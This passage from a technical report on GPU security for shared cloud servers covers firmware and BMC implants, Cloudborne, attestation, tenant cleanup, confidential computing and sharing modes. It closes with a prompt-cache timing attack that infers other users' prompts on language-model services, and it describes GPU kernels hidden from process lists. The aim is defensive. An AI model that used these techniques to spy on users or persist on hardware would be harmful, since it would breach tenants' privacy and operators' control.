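| A GPU reset | The driver, or firmware files on the host's disk | Administrator on the host | Reinstalling the operating system | Research on Arm and NVIDIA GPUs |
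| A reinstalled operating system | Flash memory on the server's boards or the GPU card | Administrator on the host, and firmware that accepts the change | Rewriting the flash memory | An implant found in use in a server's management controller, none in a GPU |
| A change of tenant | The same flash memory | Control of a rented server | Rewriting the flash memory before the next rental | A harmless test on IBM's cloud |

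A tenant in a container has none of these rights at first but may be able to gain them, for example through page-table corruption. A malicious virtual machine could also exploit a flaw, CVE-2024-0146, to corrupt memory in the host's virtual GPU manager and perhaps run code there, according to NVIDIA's description in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

### After the process ends

When a CPU program exits, the driver normally destroys its GPU context, and its kernels stop. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) reviews research by Balzarotti and colleagues in which malware avoided this cleanup on Intel GPUs. The malware first disabled the driver's timeout, which stops kernels that run too long. It then launched a kernel and killed its own CPU process just afterward. The kernel kept running, but the server's process list no longer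 showed a program using the GPU.

An investigator could still find this kernel in the driver's records. A more elaborate version deleted those records too, and inspecting main memory then revealed neither the kernel nor the memory it could reach. Both versions need administrator rights, and the second also requires knowledge of the driver's internals.

Another experiment in the survey suggests that a hidden kernel could be used to log keystrokes. A small CPU program ran once at startup to find where the server stored keyboard input in main memory. A GPU kernel then read that location every 100 milliseconds and recorded every keystroke.

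The survey is eight years old, and GPUs have changed since. Balzarotti and colleagues worked with GPUs that could not interrupt a running kernel, whereas the NVIDIA cards in Kim and colleagues' timing study interrupted one after about two milliseconds. This change alone doesn't rule out the trick, because an interrupted kernel can still resume later. An operator can test the installed driver by starting a long, harmless kernel, killing its process, and checking whether the card goes idle.

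A GPU reset stops any kernel that has survived this way. Some of its code may remain in device memory, but nothing launches it again.

### After a GPU reset

To survive a reset, the code must be stored somewhere the GPU loads from when it restarts, such as the host's disk. NVIDIA's firmware for the GSP comes with the driver, and Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones and small computers, also load firmware for their control processor from a file on the host.

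*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes MOLE, an attack on Mali GPUs that alters the firmware of the control processor, which schedules the GPU's work and manages its memory. Nothing checked the vendor's signature on this firmware before the processor ran it, so an attacker who controlled the operating-system kernel could supply an altered version. The altered firmware copied protected data out of the GPU at more than 40 MB per second, fast enough to take a 4 GB model in under two minutes. It could also change a neural network's answers while everything else looked normal.

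An attacker with that much control of an ordinary server could already read most of its data. MOLE matters because some Arm systems are designed to protect GPU data even from the operating system, and the altered firmware bypassed that protection. MOLE was an attack on confidentiality, and Hasan does not discuss how long the altered firmware lasts. If the altered file stays on the disk, it should load again at each reset. Reinstalling the operating system from a clean copy should remove it.

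Hasan's proposed defence, FAARM, moves the check to Arm's secure monitor, a small program with more privilege than the operating system. The monitor verifies the vendor's signature, rejects old versions, and locks the memory that holds the firmware so that nobody can replace it after the check. In Hasan's tests, FAARM blocked every altered image and added 1.34 milliseconds on average. But those tests ran in an emulation on Google Colab, an online programming service, rather than on a Mali GPU, so they support the design's logic but give little evidence of its speed on a real chip. The version rule also needs a small correction, because it accepts only a version number higher than the last one accepted, which would block the current firmware the next time the device starts.

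Malicious code can also hide in the GPU's driver. According to Mittal and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues altered NVIDIA's driver while the operating system was loading it, so that an ordinary GPU program could reach sensitive parts of the server's main memory. Resetting the GPU does not repair an altered driver, so the operator has to replace it. Reinstalling the whole system is safer, because an attacker who could change the driver could change other software too.

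### After reinstalling the operating system

Most servers contain a second, smaller computer called the baseboard management controller (BMC), which administrators use to remotely switch the server on and off, see its screen and install an operating system. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) points out that the BMC has its own processor, memory and operating system, and keeps running while the host is off. Its firmware is on a separate flash chip, so reinstalling the host's operating system, or even replacing the disk, leaves the firmware unchanged.

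A BMC can affect the host in ways that the host's operating system can't detect. On some HPE servers it can read and write a 16 MB window of the host's memory, and on Dell servers it supplies software that the host runs before the operating system loads. An attacker who controls the BMC might therefore be able to infect a system that the operator has just reinstalled.

An attacker with administrator rights on the host often needs no password to get into the BMC. Moore found that several BMC designs grant administrator rights to any request the host sends through the server's internal channels. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) explains that the only remaining barrier is then the BMC's signature check on new firmware. Some BMCs lacked that check, and others had bugs that let attackers bypass it.

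In 2021 the security company Amnpardaz reported that attackers had used such an implant, iLOBleed, in HPE management controllers since about 2020. The malicious firmware could wipe the server's disks on command. When an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, the implant faked the upgrade and stayed in place. Attackers have since exploited other BMC flaws. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. This flaw lets an attacker into some controllers by forging one line of a web request.

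NVIDIA's HGX boards, which carry eight GPUs in many data-centre servers, also have their own controller, the HGX Management Controller (HMC). *CVE-2024-0114 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw on boards with Hopper GPUs that could let an administrator of the BMC become an administrator of the HMC and possibly run code there. In September 2025, GCVE (2025) listed a flaw with the same description, CVE-2025-23337, on the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. An attacker who gets into the BMC may therefore reach the HMC too, and an operator who checks only the BMC would not detect this.

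Other NVIDIA flaws affect the firmware of the GPUs more directly, although their stated effects are milder:

- CVE-2024-0141 is in the vBIOS, the firmware that starts a GPU, on Hopper HGX boards. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-0141 Detail* (2025), a tenant with ordinary access to a GPU could put it into a bad state, which might make it unavailable.
- CVE-2025-23301 is a vBIOS misconfiguration that could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debugging access. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates it 4.2 out of 10 and again lists only denial of service as a possible effect.
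- CVE-2025-23302, described in NVD's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail*, is the same kind of misconfiguration in a component that NVIDIA calls LS10.

CVE-2024-0141 is the most worrying of the three for a provider, because a tenant can reach it without administrator rights. But none of the three descriptions mentions permanent changes to GPU firmware. A more serious firmware flaw appeared in August 2026 in the DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop machine. A privileged attacker could write outside the intended memory and might run code, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026), which rates the flaw 8.2. Few operators would share a DGX Spark among strangers, but one passed between members of a laboratory needs the update.

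None of these works reports a GPU firmware implant in use. Gould (2026), in *GPUs, the next frontier for security professionals*, warns of a "forever compromise" in which an attacker controls the card itself and survives reboots and disk wipes. Gould's employer, Stealthium, is building GPU security software and would have reason to publicise a real case, but Gould describes none in the talk. The GPU malware that has appeared in practice is simpler. Gould mentions CoffeeLoader, which decrypts its code on the GPU to hide from security software on the CPU, and Mittal and colleagues mention a Bitcoin miner that someone hid in a video-game service's software, neither of which needed to alter the card's firmware.

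For a full attack, a container tenant would have to gain control of the host, get from the host into the BMC, and install firmware that remains after the tenant leaves. Researchers have shown each step on some machine, but nobody in these studies carried out all three steps on one GPU server.

### After a change of tenant

A customer who rents a bare-metal server, a whole machine without virtualisation, can skip the first of those steps. In 2018 the security company Eclypsium tested whether altered firmware would survive IBM's preparations for the next customer, and called the weakness Cloudborne.

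They rented a server from SoftLayer, which had become part of IBM Cloud, and recorded its serial number. Its BMC already had the latest firmware. They flipped one bit inside a comment in a text file, which didn't affect how the firmware worked, and installed the altered copy. They also created an extra administrator account on the BMC. Then they returned the server and kept requesting rentals until they got the same machine back. They had picked a data centre with few servers of that type to make this easier.

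IBM's process deleted the extra account but left the altered firmware in place. It also didn't clear the BMC's logs or change its main password, so a new customer could have seen traces of the previous customer's activity, and a former customer would still have known the password.

The test showed that firmware could pass from one customer to another, but it did not include a working backdoor. It covered one provider and one manufacturer's hardware, with no GPUs. However, GPU servers have the same kind of controller, and John Loucaides of Eclypsium told Data Center Knowledge that the problem could occur at any cloud provider.

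Eclypsium reported the weakness to IBM in September 2018. IBM responded publicly on 25 February 2019, the day before Eclypsium published its findings. According to The Register (2019), IBM began rewriting the firmware of every BMC before giving a server to another customer, even if the firmware appeared up to date. It also began erasing the logs and replacing the passwords, and said it had found no sign of malicious use.

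IBM rated the flaw low severity, and SC Media quotes the company as saying that a BMC's limited processing power and memory make such attacks difficult. IBM also gave each customer's BMCs a separate private network. Eclypsium rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, because a BMC can read the host's files and memory and send data out over the network. Eclypsium's argument is stronger, because stealing a password or an encryption key takes very little computing power, and a separate network does not remove firmware already on the machine.

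### Signed firmware, secure boot and attestation

Cloudborne worked because the BMC accepted firmware that its manufacturer had not approved. A signature prevents this. The manufacturer runs the firmware through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number, and signs that number with a private key. Before installing new firmware, the device calculates the hash itself and uses the matching public key to check it against the signature. Changing even one bit of the firmware, as Eclypsium did, would give a different hash, and the check would fail.

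A signature shows who approved the firmware, but not that the firmware is safe. An attacker may install an old version with a valid signature and a known bug, so the device also needs a record of the oldest version it may accept. A bug in the current version may let an attacker take control after the device checks the signature. Anyone who steals the manufacturer's private key can sign malicious firmware.

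Secure boot applies the check every time the device starts, so it can catch changes that somebody made directly to the flash chip. The first code to run is in memory that nobody can rewrite. It checks the next piece of firmware before running it, that piece checks the one after, and so on. If a check fails, the device does not start or loads a spare copy. Secure boot protects only the device it runs on, so if a server checks its host's firmware but not its BMC's, an attacker can still alter the BMC.

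Attestation lets someone outside the device find out what it is running:

1. The verifier, a program on another computer, sends the device a random number.
2. While starting, the device has recorded a hash of each piece of firmware it loaded. It now signs these hashes and the random number with a private key that is built into the chip.
3. The verifier checks that the signature belongs to a genuine device and that the random number is the one it sent. This prevents an attacker from replaying an old report.
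4. The verifier compares each hash with the reference value that the manufacturer published for that version.

NVIDIA offers attestation on the H100 and later data-centre GPUs as part of confidential computing. The GPU produces a signed report containing hashes of its firmware. This report is much better evidence that the firmware is unaltered than a version number, because altered firmware can display any version number but can't produce the right signature without the chip's key. Attestation depends on secure boot to ensure that the code recording the hashes is genuine.

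A matching report doesn't guarantee that the server is safe. If an attacker took over the firmware while it was running, the report may still match, because the device recorded the hashes when it started. An old, vulnerable version will match the reference values for that version, so the verifier must also check that the version is recent enough. A GPU's report also doesn't cover the server's BMC, which is the part that Eclypsium altered.

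### Returning a GPU server to the pool

A provider should start the server from its own clean image before running these checks, because an attacker may have changed the tools in the operating system that the last tenant used. If the tenant had a virtual machine, the provider should destroy it and run the checks from the host.

1. End all work on the GPUs. The operator stops the tenant's containers and processes and then checks that each card is idle. This can fail if a kernel has outlived its process, since the process list won't show it. A card that stays busy when no program should be using it needs a reset before anyone investigates further.

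2. Reset each GPU. This stops leftover kernels and clears corrupted page tables. The reset fails as a defence if the host then loads altered firmware or an altered driver back onto the card, so the operator should reinstall the host's operating system and driver from a trusted copy and reset the GPUs again.

3. Clear the memory. This means device memory, local memory and registers, which a reset may not erase. The step has failed if a canary test still finds the old value. The step removes the previous tenant's data, but it has no effect on code in flash memory.

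4. Compare firmware measurements with the vendor's reference values. On GPUs that support attestation, a verifier on another machine should request a fresh report from every card. A difference may mean that someone has altered the firmware, but it may also mean that the operator has the reference values for another version. The operator should keep the server out of service until the cause is clear. On cards without attestation, the operator can only read the version number and reinstall the vendor's firmware, which is weaker evidence because altered firmware could fake both.

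5. Check the BMC and, on an HGX board, the HMC. The operator should rewrite their firmware even when the version looks current, delete unknown accounts, erase the logs and change the passwords. The rewriting can fail in the way iLOBleed showed, because the update usually goes through the controller that may be infected. A more reliable method is to read or write the flash chip with separate equipment, but that means opening the server, so few providers could do it after every rental. Controllers with secure boot make the remote method much safer.

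The BMC comes last because it takes the most work, but an infected BMC could have interfered with the earlier steps. If the operator finds a change in the BMC, it should repair the BMC and repeat the whole procedure, including reinstalling the host.

The steps needed between tenants depend on what the previous tenant could reach. A customer who had a whole bare-metal server could reach every place in the table, so the provider should do all five steps each time. A tenant with a virtual machine and its own GPU controls the driver and can send commands directly to the card, but can reach the BMC only by escaping from the virtual machine. The provider should do at least the first four steps after this tenant leaves, and can check the BMC on a schedule. When one container user on a shared laboratory server replaces another, ending the first user's work and clearing the memory is usually enough.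 The administrator needs the full procedure if there are signs that somebody took over the host, such as many corrected memory errors followed by an unexplained GPU reset.

Eclypsium also advises customers to check a rented server before putting anything sensitive on it, and to consider rewriting the firmware themselves. Customers of large clouds often can't do this because they have no access to the BMC. They can still request an attestation report from the GPU, if the card and the rental type allow it, and ask the provider whether it rewrites the management controllers' firmware after every customer. A provider that only updates controllers whose firmware has an old version number would have missed Eclypsium's change, because that BMC was already up to date.

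## Choosing how workloads may share a device

The sharing modes that protect tenants best also leave the most hardware idle. The table below rates five modes against the four kinds of harm. "Open" means a published attack works in that mode, or nothing in the mode would stop one. "Reduced" means the mode blocks only some attacks. "Closed" means no published work shows a way for another tenant to cause that harm.

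The last column compares the cost of one small job, a chatbot that uses 10 GB of an 80 GB H100 and would keep the whole card busy for a tenth of the day.

| Mode | Reading leftover data | Inferring from timing | Corrupting memory | Leaving code behind | GPU-hours a day for the small job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | Open | Open | Open | Reduced | 3.0 |
| MIG | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced, but untested | Reduced | 3.4 |
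| Time-sliced virtual GPU | Open | Open | Open, but untested | Reduced | 3.0 |
| Whole GPU | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | 24 |
| Whole server with eight GPUs | Reduced | Closed | Closed | Open | 192 |

The GPU-hours assume that similar jobs fill the rest of the card. Eight such jobs fit in the H100's memory, so under time slicing or with virtual GPUs each accounts for an eighth of the card's GPU-hours for the day. MIG allows seven instances, so each accounts for a seventh. Almost all the saving therefore comes from sharing the card at all. Moving the small job from a whole GPU to a MIG instance cuts its GPU-hours by 86%, while moving it from MIG to time slicing saves less than half a GPU-hour more.

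MIG limits a job's peak speed. A job on a time-sliced card can use all of the card's compute units while no other job is running, but a job in the smallest MIG instance never gets more than a seventh of them. Many cards, including the RTX A6000, don't offer MIG.

Several ratings depend on how the operator sets up the machine. Time slicing can leak leftover data because some cards don't clear their memory and AMD's clearing mode is off by default. The risk is lower if the operator turns that mode on or the card passes a canary test. When a customer has a whole GPU or server, only the next customer could find leftover data, and only if the provider doesn't clear the memory first.

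The two ratings marked as untested are judgements, because no one has reported a Rowhammer attack between MIG instances or virtual GPUs. MIG has the better rating because the hardware divides the memory and the large cards that offer it have so far shown no bit flips. However, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24197* describes a flaw in NVIDIA's Linux driver that could corrupt data or hang the GPU while an administrator is changing the MIG partitions.

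Giving each tenant a whole GPU still leaves some risk of corruption, because a tenant in a container can use bit flips on its own card to take over the server. A tenant in a virtual machine would take over only that virtual machine, unless it also found a way to escape it. Renting out whole servers removes the other tenants, but it gives each customer enough control to alter the firmware, so the provider has to clean the machine thoroughly between rentals.

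### How confidential computing works on a GPU

All these modes assume that the tenant trusts whoever runs the server. Confidential computing removes most of the need for that trust. It also helps protect against other tenants, because a tenant who takes over the host has the same powers as a dishonest operator.

The protection begins on the CPU. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX can run a confidential virtual machine, whose main memory the CPU encrypts so that the host can't read it. NVIDIA's GPUs from the H100 onwards can join such a machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the process, which has five main stages:

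1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. According to NVIDIA, the reset locks the GPU's memory until the firmware has erased it, along with the registers and on-chip memory.
2. The host assigns the GPU to a confidential virtual machine. When NVIDIA's driver loads there, it and the GPU's firmware carry out a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over a connection that others can read.
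3. The virtual machine requests an attestation report, to check that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware.
4. The user marks the GPU as ready, and the driver starts accepting work.
5. At the end, the system clears the GPU before it shuts down the virtual machine. The keys exist only for that session.

Users should not skip the third stage. According to NVIDIA (2025), they can mark the GPU as ready by hand, and a GPU in developer mode is marked as ready from the start. Developer mode keeps the encryption but leaves on the performance counters, which a spy could use. Attestation fails on a GPU in that mode, so a user who runs the check will notice.

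The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so data travels through a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary main memory that both can access. The driver encrypts a prompt and puts it in the buffer. The GPU copies the encrypted prompt across the PCIe bus and decrypts it in a protected region of its own memory. The reply comes back the same way.

The encryption method, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, also attaches a tag to each message so the receiver can detect changes. Both sides count their messages and use the count in the encryption. If an attacker records a valid message and sends it again, the receiver rejects it because the receiver's count has increased.

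Weights, prompts and intermediate results are unencrypted inside the GPU because the compute units can only work on unencrypted data. On the H100, the memory chips are in the same package as the processor, and a firewall keeps the host from reading the protected region of memory. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has its memory outside the package, so it also encrypts the traffic between the processor and memory.

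One confidential virtual machine can use several GPUs. With the H100 and H200, all eight GPUs in a server must be assigned to the same virtual machine, and the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. NVIDIA removed that encryption to improve speed. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic too.

Most of the extra work is in moving data to and from the card, so a model that stays in device memory should lose little speed. NVIDIA reports "minimal performance overheads" for the language model Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell GPUs. This is the vendor's own test of one model, so operators should measure their own workloads, especially those that move data continually.

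### What researchers found in NVIDIA's system

Much of this system is closed, so outsiders can check only parts of it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, a separate team from the one that wrote *Behind Bars*, examined it on an H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (MLSys 2026). They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source driver, recorded the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, and examined it as a malicious host would.

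Gu, Valdez and colleagues first tested the firewall. In normal mode, a host can read many of the GPU's control registers, the small memory locations that hold its settings and status. Their program tried to read every address in the 16 MB range that contains these registers, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned other values. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of these registers do, and the researchers ask it to explain why they need to stay visible.

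They then studied six routes between the virtual machine and the GPU. An H100 protects these routes with 44 separate keys, including 32 for the engines that copy data.

| Route | What a malicious host could see or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | The contents are encrypted, but most of the information about each command is not. The host could follow its progress and perhaps make commands repeat, change order or disappear. |
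| Small memory transfers by the control processor | Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of up to 256 bytes, so timing could reveal their size. |
| Reports of memory faults | The host can see that a fault has happened, but not the report itself. |
| Moving pages between CPU and GPU memory | Some command queues and completion signals have no protection. |
| Erasing freed memory | The commands are signed but readable, and the signals that report completion have no protection. |
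| Data and kernels of CUDA programs | Unknown, because NVIDIA's software for this is closed. |

The confirmed leaks expose information about the GPU's activity, not the prompts or weights. The possible tampering is more worrying. If a host could forge the signal that an erasure had finished, the driver might reuse memory before it was erased. Changing the command queues might redirect the GPU to malicious commands, although the GPU's signature check may stop it from running them. The researchers did not turn these weaknesses into a working attack on a tenant's data.

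The last row limits how reassuring the study is, because CUDA programs carry the weights and prompts that most tenants want to protect, and the researchers could only infer how NVIDIA must be encrypting them. They tested two driver versions, from the 550 and 570 series, and did not test Blackwell or multi-GPU modes. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA before publication.

### Whether MIG and confidential computing work together

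Combining MIG with confidential computing would let a provider give each customer a protected seventh of a GPU. NVIDIA's first white paper on confidential computing listed a virtual machine with part of a GPU as one of the confidential modes. Gu and colleagues date the driver for single GPUs to February 2024 and the driver for several GPUs to February 2025, but the MIG driver had not been released when they wrote *Behind Bars*.

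There is no sign in NVIDIA's later documents that it has. Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 update of the white paper covers only whole GPUs, with a footnote that reads, "The GPUs are not shared among VMs." In *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user who got an error when trying to turn on both MIG and confidential computing was told that the combination "is not currently supported". Another user later pointed to an NVIDIA product page that seemed to promise it, but nobody answered.

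NVIDIA's confidential containers run protected workloads under Kubernetes. According to their *Release Notes*, versions 1.0.0 and 1.1.0, both from 2026, support cards from the H100 to the B300, but only as whole GPUs. An earlier preview explicitly excluded virtual GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Platform Support*.

As of October 2026, an operator should assume that confidential computing needs at least one whole GPU per tenant. The H100 already has hardware meant to support confidential computing on a GPU shared between tenants, so a new driver could allow this without new cards.

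Confidential tenants can't time-slice a GPU either, and NVIDIA doesn't support MPS in this mode. Several confidential virtual machines can share a server, with one GPU each. But under Kubernetes, every GPU in the server must be in confidential mode, so a provider can't convert just one card for a single customer.

### What the vendor leaves out

Nertney and Mandakolathur list two kinds of threat as out of scope, "Sophisticated physical attacks" and "Denial of service attacks". The protection does cover what they call basic physical attacks, such as recording traffic on the PCIe bus. Gu, Valdez and colleagues' example of a sophisticated attack is opening the chip's package to probe its memory, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. An operator can deny service by cutting a tenant's power or network at any time, and encryption can't prevent that.

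Neither the list of covered threats nor the list of excluded ones mentions timing. The white paper's section on side channels deals with the server's management controller, a debugging port and the performance counters, all of which confidential mode restricts. NVIDIA's claim to have mitigated cache attacks is easy to support while every tenant has a whole GPU, because no other tenant uses the same cache. It would be harder to support with MIG, where memory barriers affect every instance.

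Encryption doesn't change how much data a GPU moves or when, so the leak that Song and colleagues found through the server's main memory should remain, though they did not test it with confidential computing. The operator can also measure the size and timing of every encrypted transfer. For a chatbot, that could reveal when people use it and roughly how much they write.

The protection also depends on the CPU. The virtual machine holds the data before it reaches the GPU and has full control of the card, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. Researchers have found a series of flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX, and tenants rely on the operator to install the updates.

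Long sessions are also less secure because an encryption key becomes less safe the more data it encrypts. In August 2025, NVIDIA did not support changing keys during a session on Blackwell GPUs or in the eight-GPU mode for the H100 and H200. In the eight-GPU mode, the tenant has to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

### A public service on open models

The three cases below give costs in GPU-hours, which readers can convert to money using a provider's current price. The workloads are assumed, to illustrate how to choose a sharing arrangement, and readers should replace them with measured ones.

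Suppose a company offers a chatbot that runs on a published model. Its users send text but can't run code, so they can't carry out the attacks in this report that require running a kernel on the GPU. Demand averages four GPUs of work and peaks at seven. The company rents seven whole GPUs, so it uses 96 of the 168 GPU-hours it rents each day.

Whole GPUs suit this service. The company could save at most the 72 idle GPU-hours by letting strangers use the spare time, and those strangers would run their own kernels on cards that hold its customers' conversations. The company could more safely fill the gaps with its own work, such as testing new models, or return GPUs at night. Returning them for half of the idle hours would cut the bill by 21%.

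The remaining leaks matter little here. Everybody may know which model the company runs, and a busy service answers many prompts at once, which hides the length of each reply. But all the customers' prompts are in the same process, so no sharing mode separates them from each other, and the company's own software has to keep them apart.

Confidential computing would add little cost for this company because it already pays for whole GPUs. It would mostly protect the customers from the provider. The company would have to accept NVIDIA's restrictions. On the H100, for example, a virtual machine can have either one GPU or all eight.

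The choice would change if customers could upload their own code, because each would then be a tenant and need at least a separate MIG instance. It would also change if demand were much smaller. A service that needs only a tenth of a GPU would pay seven times as much for a whole card as for the smallest instance.

### A hospital's private model

Suppose a hospital has trained a model with seven billion parameters on its own patient letters and wants to run it on a rented H100. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take 14 GB, so the model would fit in a MIG instance with two of the seven compute slices and 20 GB of memory. Staff use the model on and off for 60 hours a week, and it is idle most of that time.

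A whole GPU with confidential computing suits the hospital best, because the letters and the weights are both sensitive and the hospital doesn't know the provider's staff. The hospital would pay for 60 GPU-hours a week. If the provider charges in proportion to size, it would pay for only about 17 if it rented two sevenths of a GPU for the same hours, so the protection makes the bill about three and a half times as large.

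The main drawback of this choice is its price, because the hospital pays for a whole card and uses only a small part of it. The provider can still see when staff send requests and roughly how long the requests are. The hospital also needs someone who can check the attestation report before the first letter goes to the server. It has to restart the session whenever the virtual machine shuts down for the night, though restarting does have the advantage that each new session gets new keys.

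Without confidential computing, a MIG instance would protect the letters from other customers fairly well. No published attack has read data across MIG instances, and the timing leaks would mostly show which known model the hospital's model resembles and how long its replies are. If the hospital trusts the provider's staff and its contract covers them, it could reasonably choose the cheaper MIG instance. The MIG instance would also be the better choice if a driver supported MIG and confidential computing together.

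A larger model could cost much more to run. If it needed two H100s, the hospital would have to rent all eight GPUs in the server, or 480 GPU-hours a week, to keep the protection. Blackwell GPUs would then be cheaper if the provider offers confidential machines with only two of them.

A hospital that owns its server has no outside operator to guard against, so it can choose a sharing mode based on how much it trusts its own departments.

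### A university cluster

Finally, suppose a university department wants to serve 24 people who work at the same time. Each needs 10 GB of device memory and would keep a whole H100 busy for a tenth of the time. All of them have accounts, and most are students.

| Arrangement | H100s needed | Time for a job that takes one minute on a whole card |
|---|---|---|
| One card each | 24 | 1 minute |
| MIG, seven instances per card | 4 | About 7 minutes |
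| Time slicing, eight people per card | 3 | 1 minute alone, about 2 minutes with one other active user |

MIG needs one more card than time slicing and 20 fewer than giving everyone their own. With time slicing, a student has the card alone almost half the time if the other seven work independently (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). For short experiments, the speed of having a whole card may matter more to students than isolation.

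MIG is still the better default, because it limits what an intruder with a stolen password could reach and stops one student from using up the others' memory. Time slicing is reasonable within a single research group, where people already share their data. The department can assign whole cards to long training jobs through a queue.

The main difficulty with MIG is managing it. If the department uses small instances by day and whole cards at night, an administrator has to end the jobs on a card before changing its partitions. The department should install a driver that fixes CVE-2026-24197 before scheduling these changes, because the flaw affects repartitioning.

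The RTX A6000, an older workstation card, has no MIG and is vulnerable to bit flips, so the department should turn on ECC and the IOMMU and let only people it trusts share the card. Confidential computing would add little on either kind of card, because the university runs the machines itself and its most likely attacker is someone with a student account.

The choice would change if the department let outside companies use the cluster, or if a project brought in patient records. Those users should have whole cards, and their work should run in virtual machines rather than containers, so that taking over a virtual machine doesn't give access to the server. The department should clear the cards before anyone else uses them.

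## Getting a hardware flaw repaired, and why the vendor has to do it

A stricter sharing mode limits what a hostile tenant can do, but it doesn't repair the flaw. For most leaks and bit flips on GPUs, the GPU vendor has to do that. The case for this is strong but has limits that matter to anyone waiting for a repair.

### What only the vendor can do

Nobody can change a chip's circuits after it leaves the factory, so only a new chip design from the vendor can remove a fault in them. Firmware can be updated, but a GPU with secure boot accepts only versions the vendor has signed, so it rejects a customer's repair as well as an attacker's firmware. Many of NVIDIA's libraries for CUDA programs are also closed source, which makes them hard for customers to repair.

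A customer who could change these parts would still need to know how they work. Sorensen and Khlaaf point out that CPU instruction sets come with volumes of documentation, while NVIDIA publishes a few short tables for its GPUs. NVIDIA's engineers could presumably have looked up whether launching a kernel in one MIG instance triggers memory barriers that reach the others, but Gu and colleagues needed a long series of experiments to learn that it does.

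One repair by the vendor also reaches every customer. Without one for LeftoverLocals, users have to make each of their own kernels erase its local memory. If a cluster has 200 users and each runs software with 100 kernels that use local memory, up to 20,000 kernels have to be found and edited. Many of them are inside other people's libraries, and the next version of a library undoes the edits. Any forgotten kernel still leaks. A change in the driver covers every kernel, including those nobody has written yet. Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that a compiler could insert the erasing instructions automatically, but they think the driver is the right place for the repair.

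The vendor's promise of isolation is a better reason why it owes customers a repair than its ability to make one. NVIDIA sells MIG as a way to keep a cloud's customers apart. A company that ships a driver for Vulkan, a common programming interface for GPUs, accepts a specification that forbids the driver from breaking the operating system's rules on which processes can see each other's memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf argue that several GPUs clearly violated this specification. Where the vendor has not promised isolation, the obligation is much weaker. NVIDIA says that time slicing provides no memory isolation, so an operator who puts strangers on a time-sliced card has knowingly taken that risk.

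### Limits of the argument

When a driver's source code is public, others besides the vendor can mitigate a flaw. Google, which makes the ChromeOS operating system used on Chromebooks, scheduled its own mitigations for LeftoverLocals on AMD and Qualcomm GPUs for 16 January 2024, the day the flaw became public. AMD began releasing its mitigations in May. NVIDIA publishes the code of its Linux driver too, and Lin, Yan and colleagues modified it to find out where it puts page tables.

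A skilled operator could use the same code to add a defence, but it would have to add it again to every new release and could not change the firmware. Google could justify that effort because it maintains an operating system for a great many users, but a university department usually can't.

Bit flips are harder to repair, because no update can make a memory cell hold its charge better. The GPUThor researchers say that a complete repair needs new hardware, according to The Next Web. The vendor can still reduce the damage. GPUBreach reached the server from the GPU because NVIDIA's driver trusted data that the GPU had written. Lin, Yan and colleagues propose that the driver copy such data to a separate buffer and check it before use. This would not stop the flips, but it would block their route to a root shell. The team also confirmed the driver flaw on other NVIDIA GPUs and driver versions,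 according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, so the repair would be useful beyond the one card used in the attack.

The GPU vendor may not make the memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron produce most graphics memory, and the standards body JEDEC writes the specifications. The countermeasure that GPUThor evaded is inside the memory chip. A GPU vendor can choose better chips and add its own error correction, but the memory makers have to add a counter for every row, preferably following the standard so that they all build it the same way.

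A repair protects users only once the operator uses it. AMD's clearing mode is off by default, and a cloud provider gave Lin, Qu and colleagues no way to turn on ECC. That was the provider's decision, not a fault in the GPU.

NVIDIA makes the same distinction in the rules of its bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, for the Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to a GPU. NVIDIA won't accept a report that a container with access to a GPU can see the GPU's state, because "GPUs are not namespace-aware", meaning they don't recognise the boundaries between containers. NVIDIA also leaves the cluster's operator to restrict which workloads may request a GPU through certain labels.

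### Prompt caches, a timing leak in software

Some timing leaks look like hardware flaws but have nothing to do with the GPU's design. The best example is the leak from a language-model service's prompt cache.

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can answer. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, so the serving software stores the intermediate results in a cache. When a new prompt begins the same way, the software reuses them and the answer starts sooner. If all customers share the cache, one customer can test whether another has recently sent a particular text.

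Suppose a clinic's staff begin every request with a standard form, followed by a patient's name and diagnosis. An attacker who has the form sends it repeatedly, each time with a different guess at the name and diagnosis. Most replies take 0.4 seconds to start, but one takes 0.1 seconds, which suggests that somebody else has already sent that name and diagnosis.

The attack has practical difficulties. The cache matches text from the beginning, so a wrong word early in a guess stops everything after it from matching. Some serving programs match only whole blocks of tokens. The attacker's own guesses also enter the cache, so the attacker can test each one only once until its entry expires.

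This attack resembles those that time a neighbour's kernels. The attacker needs no special rights, reads no forbidden memory and learns about someone else's prompt from a delay. Unlike in those attacks, the attacker doesn't have to run code on the GPU or know which GPU the service uses. The operator can stop the leak by turning off the shared cache, but moving to another vendor's chips would not stop it.

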